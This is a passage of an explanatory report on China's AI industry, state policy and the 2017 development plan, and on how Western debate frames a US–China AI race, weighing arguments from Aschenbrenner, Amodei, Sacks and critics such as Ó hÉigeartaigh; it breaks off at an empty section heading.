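# Chinese AI Development and How Western Debate on AI Risk Portrays It

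## Who builds AI in China and what the Western debate is about

China is a clear second to the United States in artificial intelligence (AI), and they are the only two countries where several developers build systems close to the most capable in the world. In March 2026, Chinese developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely followed index, according to Chen's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

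Because of that position, China comes up in most Western arguments about the risks of AI. Supporters of strict rules for American AI companies have to answer the objection that China would then pull ahead. People who want the two governments to agree on limits have to explain why Beijing would keep its word. Both arguments depend on claims about Chinese companies, officials and plans, and few people who make or hear those claims read Chinese.

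### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar a little higher, at the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. (US official documents of late 2026 also write "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a different sense.)

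The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The national plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Given the Chinese term, this could refer to a machine that rivals people or, about as plausibly, to a model that serves many industries.

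A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can do all this without restriction. Chinese experts use both terms in much the same way. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which a mostly Chinese group wrote with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, among others, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. Its definition is broader, though, and includes software agents and robots that run on such models.

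Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. The United States restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, so the term comes up often in this debate.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Rendall and colleagues count it as the third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. The World Internet Conference report also includes it, under "catastrophic and existential risks", so the idea also appears in Chinese discussion.

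### The companies

Five large technology platforms make frontier models alongside their older businesses.

| Platform | What it makes | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing; the Qwen models | Shareholders; listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | The WeChat messaging app and games; the Hunyuan models | Shareholders; listed in Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Douyin, the Chinese TikTok; the Doubao assistant | Private investors, founders and staff |
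| Baidu | China's best-known search engine; the ERNIE models | Shareholders; listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment and phones; Ascend AI chips; the Pangu models | Its employees, through a trade-union committee |

Alibaba comes closest to the American pattern of one firm owning every layer, according to *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues), but the other four all hold a meaningful share of the market for AI cloud services. ByteDance leads the narrower business of selling access to models, with 37.5% in the first half of 2025. Caixin Global (2025) put the whole Chinese market for that business at 1.29 billion yuan, about $184 million, for those six months. Alibaba alone plans to invest far more than that in AI, over $53 billion in three years, according to testimony to a US House committee by Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution. Huawei sells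 about half of all Chinese-made AI chips, and Chan credits it with coordinating the chip factories and toolmakers that are trying to replace foreign suppliers.

The start-ups are younger and much smaller. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of share registers by a firm that traces corporate ownership, identifies five as the leaders. Three of them come up very often in Western debate.

| Start-up | What it makes | Who owns it |
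|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Hangzhou, 2023) | Low-cost open-weight models, above all R1 | Its founder, the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6% |
| Moonshot AI (Beijing, 2023) | The Kimi assistant and open-weight models | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8%; government bodies hold 18.1% indirectly, through funds |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (Beijing, 2019) | The GLM models, which grew out of Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026; eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% |

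The other two are MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, and StepFun, based in Shanghai. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only each firm's operating company in China, because Chinese filings don't cover companies abroad. They also measure shares of capital, which can differ from shares of votes.

The two groups are less separate than they look in the tables. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, though both also sell competing models. The start-ups need the money. Zhipu, for example, lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million yuan (about $105 million) in its latest reported year, according to Fortune (2026). Its shares still stood at more than six times their issue price in April.

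Leading figures in Chinese AI also tend to know one another. WireScreen reviewed a 2025 list of 52 of them and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most at the research laboratory the company opened in Beijing in 1998. Seven of the 52 were members of the Communist Party.

Many Chinese firms also release large models openly. Jernite and colleagues count 15 organisations in China that have published the weights of an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, against four in the United States. These counts are weak evidence of who has the best models, since the leading American companies mostly do not publish their weights.

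### State laboratories and government bodies

State science got there first. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, traces Chinese AI to a small laboratory for pattern recognition that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up around 1984. Today three state-backed institutes stand out:

- The Beijing Academy of AI does basic research and builds open models. Washington added it in March 2025 to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it.
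- The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds open models too, and works on safety. With Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, it wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, whose second version came out in July 2026.
- The Beijing Institute for General AI has the most ambitious name and an unusual theory. Its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models lead to AGI, and thinks AGI will need a body with which to act in the physical world.

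None of these institutes leads in commercial models, as Paul Triolo and Graham Webster predicted in their part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo et al., 2017). They thought government scientists were unlikely to lead because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the main national policies on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, steers investment funds and approves major projects. These powers have earned it the nickname "number one ministry", as Ding reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turns broad plans into targets for manufacturers and software firms. An early example is its three-year action plan of December 2017, available in DigiChina's *Translation*, for which the ministry convened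 30 top companies to help work out the indicators. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research.

AI companies have most reason to fear the Cyberspace Administration of China. It began as a controller of online content, and since 2023 companies have had to pass its review before offering a chatbot to the public. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this as, in effect, a licensing system. The Communist Party stands above all these bodies, and its general secretary, Xi Jinping, exerts influence through coordinating committees that outrank the ministries. Companies also receive money through government guidance funds, which are state-backed and usually invest alongside private investors.

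### The 2017 plan and its goal for 2030

The document Western writers cite most often is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on July 20, 2017. The plan was partly a response to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two professors who advised on the plan called the win a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

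The plan, translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three steps. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the advanced level worldwide. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in theory, with "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level. By 2030 it was to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications as a whole, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with related industries about ten times as large. None of the steps includes a target for human-level AI.

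The Chinese adjective translated as "primary", 主要, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no "the" or "a" to show which is meant. DigiChina has "the world's primary" centre, while Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) has "a major center". The translation therefore affects whether China appears to be aiming to be first or among the first. The rest of the sentence refers to world-leading levels, which favours the stronger reading, but the phrase alone does not prove it.

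Early reports also got the date wrong. Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) and Caixin's headline both gave 2025 as the year China planned to be a world leader. The plan set that date for only some technologies, and 2030 for general leadership.

Beyond the targets, the text contains passages that every school of interpretation can quote. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and calls for China to gain a "first-mover advantage" and for civilian and military research to contribute to each other. It also names the market as the dominant force, leaves choices of technology to companies and states that China lags in high-end chips and basic algorithms. It calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and the Chinese word translated as "safe", *anquan*, covers both safety and security.

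Specialists who read the plan at the time mostly played it down. Rogier Creemers thought it was "not a moonshot" because it lacked a single clear objective and was closer to a wish list, written partly to keep rival ministries happy. He thought it was wrong to see the plan as a ploy for world domination, but equally wrong to dismiss it as empty words, because real money would follow. Elsa Kania, in the same collection, took the ambition more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, later explained how a plan with so little detail could still have large effects. Mayors and university presidents understood from the headline goal that promoting AI would earn them rewards, and they responded with subsidies and purchases.

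According to Transformer, fear in American technology and defence circles of losing an AI race to China dates from the 2017 plan. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was warning senators that restrictions on American firms would let Chinese competitors get ahead. As early as March 2018, Jeffrey Ding listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among four myths about Chinese AI, and his own rough index put China's capabilities at about half of America's. The plan is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to lead in AI as an industry, but weak evidence that they set out in 2017 to reach AGI before anyone else.

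### From the plan to the Trump–Xi meeting

Most of these dates come from the timeline kept by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

- July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2022: The United States puts export controls on the advanced chips that Chinese developers need for training.
- July 2023: China issues final rules on public generative AI services, the first country to do so.
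- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first talks on AI risk, in Geneva.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fall nearly 17% in a day.
- April 2025: Xi Jinping calls for an "independent and controllable" Chinese supply of AI hardware and software.
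- August 2025: The State Council launches AI Plus, a ten-year policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government.
- March 2026: China's legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Chen finds "remarkably subdued" about AI.
- November 2026: Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI at a meeting in Shenzhen.

### Four portrayals and five questions

Western writers fit these facts into four pictures of China.

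- China is a rival who must not win, because the first country to reach AGI may gain a lasting hold over all the others. (Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sums up this view fairly before disputing parts of it.)
- The race is largely an American story, which companies and officials in the United States tell because it brings them contracts and keeps regulation away.
- China is a model to learn from, whose government has put rules on AI companies and AI to work in the economy while Western ones hesitated.
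- China is a necessary partner, because a system that escapes human control would endanger everyone, whichever country built it.

A person can hold more than one of these at once, and many do. They come apart on five questions of fact:

1. How far does the Chinese state direct the industry? The first picture needs officials who can turn DeepSeek or Alibaba to national ends when they choose.
2. Is China trying to build superintelligence first, or mainly to spread useful AI through its economy? A race to AGI takes two runners.
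3. How far do Chinese models trail American ones, and why? A small gap makes an American pause look risky. If the gap depends on American chips, Washington has something to bargain with.
4. What does China do about AI risk at home? Its rules could be worth copying, or they could mostly protect the Party from embarrassing chatbots.
5. What have talks between the two governments produced, and could either side check that the other was keeping an agreement?

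## The view that China is a rival who must not win

People who want the United States to beat China in AI disagree about what winning means. Some think it means building superintelligence first, and fear that the first country to do so could dominate all the others, perhaps permanently. Others think the winner will be the country whose chips, models and software the rest of the world uses. Both groups could agree with Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, but they give opposite advice on whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China.

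### The superintelligence argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have written the most about the reasons for this fear. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, on a team that looked for ways to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay with a chapter on China called *The Free World Must Prevail*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and has returned to the subject in several essays since *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024).

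Their argument begins with the claim that AGI could arrive soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for long periods and can run in many copies at once. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that, if the trend continued, AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. Opponents of racing mostly don't dispute this claim. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

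In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up. The engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes Amodei as saying that AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor without help. A small lead could then grow by itself, because the leader's AI would be the better researcher. Amadori and colleagues cite an early pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". No such lead had opened between the United States and China by May 2026, when Anthropic said in *2028* (2026) that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. The company blames smuggled chips and copying for the small gap.

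The third step, decisive strategic advantage, turns the technology into a race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Aschenbrenner illustrates it with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

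Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At roughly ten years of progress per calendar year, a two-year lead is worth about 20 years, the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A two-month lead is worth less than two years. For "mere months" to be enough, as he says they might be, progress would have to be much faster, or the leader would need an immediately decisive use of AI, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's forces. He also thinks the advantage would hold against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Amodei makes a similar argument about a longer lead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing a country three years behind in AI to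 medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War.

Aschenbrenner thinks it matters greatly which country builds advanced AI first, because AI could help a dictator stay in power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. AI that obeys one leader perfectly would remove that check, and with it the main reasons dictatorships end. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, but he points to their record, including mass surveillance and the detention of about a million Uyghurs. He says he is worried not only because "our values are better" but also because nobody knows which values are right, so he wants a world that can still notice and correct its mistakes.

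In 2024 he rated China's models level with the second tier of American labs at best, but he thought China could easily catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its labs' secrets. In ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and American labs guarded their secrets badly.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and this gives him another reason to want a lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute from making AI stronger to making it controllable, and still be ahead. He calls this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He expects that with a lead of only two months, the United States would race on "no holds barred".

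He thinks a treaty, the obvious alternative, is "fanciful". The Cold War agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win everything by secretly breaking an agreement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if all companies in democratic countries stopped, and he saw no way to enforce a halt on them.

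The policies follow fairly directly from this view. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to secure the labs against spies, keep the computing clusters in the United States and offer China a deal only once it was clear that China would lose. China would accept American safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, deny it to adversaries, build military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. He wrote that, at best, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently have the upper hand.

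The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its 2024 report and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

### How the argument has changed since 2024

Aschenbrenner was already raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis when the essay came out, Lawfare reported. A course page at Aalborg University puts the fund at over $1.5 billion. His forecasts have a mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews them and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Export controls, for example, have been looser than Aschenbrenner expected.

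Amodei has hardened his position on selling chips to China. At Davos in January 2026 he compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey, *Anthropic CEO*, 2026). But his company, Anthropic, has softened the claim that one country will take everything. It now thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests that one side can win for good. It expects a continuing contest, and wants the United States to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. This position is easier to defend, but it loses some of the original urgency because a country that falls behind can still recover.

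The proposed coalition has changed too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that its members test models for the same dangers, renounce AI-powered repression and welcome less democratic countries that meet those standards. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, worries about superintelligence and agrees with Amodei on chip controls, but he thinks that such an adversarial picture of China makes a good outcome less likely.

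### The market argument

The venture capitalist David Sacks, whom Trump chose as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known case for defining victory by market share. In his view, the United States will have won if most of the world runs American models on American chips in a few years, and China will have won if most of the world runs DeepSeek on Huawei chips.

Sacks also rejected the idea that one AI would suddenly leave the rest behind. In August 2025 he wrote that leading models were converging in performance, the opposite of what believers in a rapid take-off had predicted. That was a fair description of 2025, but the pattern may not continue once AI does most AI research itself. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of that shift.

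The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. Much of the plan is about building AI faster at home, partly by removing regulation, and selling the whole American "stack" of chips, models, software and technical standards abroad. The reasoning is that countries that can't buy these from the United States will buy them from China and then be hard to win back. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of existing chip controls, so it doesn't entirely match Sacks's position.

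The two camps disagree about selling to China, but both want friendly countries to buy American AI. Anthropic lists worldwide distribution as one of four "fronts" of the competition and praises the administration's export programme.

For someone who expects superintelligence, chips are the one thing Washington can withhold that China needs to catch up. Tarun Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor". On this view, every chip China buys would shorten the American lead when it mattered most, and no revenue from the sale could make up for that.

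People who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies think a ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China would give Huawei the world's second-largest AI market. Huawei would use the income to improve its chips, and Chinese programmers would learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Sacks used this argument in July 2025 to defend selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia ship the much stronger H200 to China with conditions.

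Amodei thinks Sacks's side has drawn the wrong lesson from the internet and telecoms, where spreading one's own technology was a sensible aim, and that AI is closer to nuclear weapons. His company, Anthropic, also disputes the market argument. Chinese data-centre firms can use American chips at home and send older Chinese ones abroad, so sales to China could help Huawei compete in other countries. Beijing was also investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the controls began. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, sales won't keep China dependent on American chips for long, though they might still earn Nvidia a lot of money in the meantime.

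The underlying disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will accelerate. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely within a few years should want tight controls even if they considerably reduce sales, while someone who thinks it very unlikely has much less reason to want them.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the idea that whoever reaches a certain level of AI can dominate anyone with a weaker system. Suppose AI improves through 30 levels. A country at level 30 may well be able to overpower one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it can overpower one at level 29. Dominance would then depend on the size of the gap, and several things keep gaps small. Followers can train on a leader's outputs, and state hackers can steal the model itself. If extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains,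 catching up is also easier than pulling away.

Manufacturing is another limit, because armies still need large numbers of drones and missiles, and robots can't yet build them very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier technologies, that AI will quickly bring military dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker.

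The China analyst Dan Wang makes the same point from recent history. He thinks that if an American lab built superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably build their own soon after, much as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replies that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in 1945, but that coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War that followed.

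Supporters of racing can answer some of these objections. Situational Awareness treats theft as the greatest threat to the American lead, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the labs locked down. And if AI can find much better training methods by itself, each generation could widen the gap, regardless of the returns from more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen and consider the question open. A decisive advantage looks possible, but only if an intelligence explosion is very fast and the leading labs keep their secrets. Neither condition held in 2026. The possibility is a reason to take precautions, but a weak basis for a plan that works only if the United States gains such an advantage.

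### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

If the United States does get well ahead, somebody still has to decide to slow down, and this part of the plan is poorly developed. Several companies would share the national lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, in an interview soon after DeepSeek's rise, that three to five American companies were building models at the frontier. If one of them stopped for six months, the others would overtake it long before China did. So only a government that can hold back all of them at once could use the lead to slow down.

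Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. The administration, they write, has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

Racing could also undermine the safety work that the lead is meant to make possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares a developer's capability frontier (how strong its AI is) with its safety range (how strong an AI it can handle safely). The danger begins when the frontier passes the range. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when this is about to happen, but a warning is useful only to a developer that can stop, and one that is racing has given up most of its ability to do so. Researchers would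 also have less time. If racing doubles the pace, they have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

Some safety work needs the most advanced models, either to study or to use as research assistants, so a slowdown would also slow that work, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant. But more advanced models don't help with problems that aren't technical, such as passing laws or reaching an understanding with Beijing, and these take time whatever the models can do.

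Amodei replies that a close race would be worse. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are level at every stage, it will be rational for both to keep pushing and nothing will stop them. Anthropic adds that companies with a Chinese competitor close behind would cut their testing short, and that governments would hesitate to regulate. This is a convincing argument that a lead makes caution possible, since a country without one can hardly risk pausing alone, but it doesn't show that anyone would be cautious.

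In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", and nobody gives up any of that lead to slow down. The three policies the company recommends there are all ways of getting or keeping a lead.

Amodei partly addresses this gap elsewhere. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government to be able to block the release of models that fail. Such a law would let the government give up some of the lead over China for safety. Without one, the argument that a lead makes AI safer depends on the goodwill of competing companies and on a government that has mostly promised them fewer rules.

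### What China would do while it was losing

The plan also depends on China conceding without a fight. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it sees that it can't win, and wants to make the offer early enough to prevent a desperate attack. He acknowledges that the country that was behind would have a strong incentive to disable the other's data centres before the gap became permanent, and he thinks the contest could well end during a world war.

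Rendall and colleagues think he passes over this too lightly. States have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States was ready to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk over an intelligence explosion it could see happening. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and Beijing claims it. The summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* includes a milder version, in which a "cornered" China looks for leverage against the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

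Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to think war unlikely. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop what looks like harmless research. But the first reason is a problem for supporters of racing. Beijing probably isn't racing towards superintelligence unless it believes in it, and if it does believe, there is a real danger of an attack.

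The deal would also require China to trust a US guarantee of non-interference, even though, on Aschenbrenner's own account, the US could destroy China's nuclear forces almost without loss. Nothing in his plan would make Washington keep its word, and the hope of an "eternal 1991" won't reassure the Chinese Communist Party, which remembers 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Supporters of racing can reply that China will compete whatever the United States does, so holding back would only let China win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present that reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. The table gives one country's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers matters.

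| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. That change alone doesn't make restraint the better choice, since a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0.

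Two other changes would. One is to make a shared race worse than losing, which would put the bottom-right number below zero and make holding back the best answer to a racing rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility and set it aside, but a good part of the dispute depends on it. Someone who thinks a race would probably end with AI out of control should prefer even a Chinese victory, provided China could keep control of what it built, unless they also think permanent dictatorship is about as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small should still prefer to race.

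The other change is to drop the assumption that the rival's choice is fixed. If an American sprint would lead China to sprint as well, the United States can't get the 4 and is choosing between 3 and 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mainly on this point. Its strength depends on whether China has already decided to race, which can only be judged from evidence about China, not from game theory.

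### Power in American hands

The last weak step is the assumption that an American monopoly on superintelligence would be safe. The fear about China is that whoever controls the AI no longer needs anyone else's consent, but that danger comes from the technology as much as from the country. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with such power would find it terribly tempting to crush opposition, and he offers little beyond the hope that the tradition of the American founders will hold.

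Amodei doesn't think AI can safely be left entirely to governments or to companies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argues that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, to put those used abroad under the oversight of courts or a legal panel that could switch them off, and to stop the government from buying data on citizens in bulk. He would also give people facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's.

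Supporters of this view can fairly answer that the United States doesn't have to be perfect to be the better choice of the two. It has elections, independent courts and a press that can embarrass its leaders, while China has one party that tolerates no organised opposition. A coalition would also spread power among several states. For someone certain that one country will dominate, this is a strong reason to prefer the United States.

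It is a weaker reason to hurry towards that outcome. Most of Amodei's safeguards are still proposals, and Congress moves slowly, as he complains. A government that got superintelligence in the next few years would probably have it before the rules meant to restrain its use. None of these safeguards would help if the AI itself were out of control, since it would then matter very little which country had built it.

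## The view that the race is largely an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, thinks the case for racing wrongly assumes that China is in the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper he put online in May 2025, he called the story of a China determined to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this line and largely agree with it.

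The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China are rivals in AI, as in much else. He rejects the strong form of the race narrative, in which both governments are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first to gain lasting power. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he says there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

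His argument combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- The story is inaccurate, because China's leaders aren't trying to reach superintelligence first.
- Many of the people who tell it gain from it, through investment, contracts or lighter regulation.
- It could make itself true if enough people act on it.

He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build it. The critics have done more work on the American side, examining who told the story and what they wanted at the time.

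### How the story spread in Washington

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published *When the Chips Are Down*, a history of the story. One co-author is Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, and another retold the history at length in Transformer. The article draws on congressional hearings, newspaper adverts and company submissions, and compares what people said about China with what they were asking for. This is a good way to find out who used the story and when, but a weaker way to find out whether the story changed any decision, because nobody knows what officials would have done without it.

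Soon after China published its 2017 plan for AI, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic describing a technological contest at least as important as the space race. That same year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to match a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". The New Yorker later reported that one official had concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is probably the most damaging case in the history, because most of the others involve worries about the future, while Altman made a factual claim about a Chinese programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of one eight years later.

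Mark Zuckerberg's warning to senators in 2018 is an early example of a company using the race with China as an argument against regulation. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Facial recognition was among the technologies he didn't want Congress to restrict. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

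Defence companies used the story of an AI race with China to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon would surely have bought some AI anyway, so not all of this was due to the warnings.

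In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it, turned the story of a race with China into proposals for government policy. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission wrote that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a five-fold rise in military spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

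Under President Biden, the story became more closely tied to AGI. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI came to focus on China. The chip controls followed in October 2022. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, a few people who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office did the key work on them. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, later an executive at Anthropic. After ChatGPT came out that November, more officials began to think that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep its lead.

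The second Trump administration kept the race but mostly dropped that reason for it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks and others redefined victory as selling American technology to the rest of the world. The day after the inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advert in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer also lists the new officials' business ties. Krishnan, for example, had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale.

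By then people were using the story to support opposite policies on chips. Anthropic cited it in favour of tighter export controls, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calls it an "open secret" in Washington that any proposal can succeed if its backers mention China. This supports the critics, because a reason that can be given for any policy probably explains little about why people favour a particular one. It also makes the story harder to blame on any single interest.

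### The case against regulation

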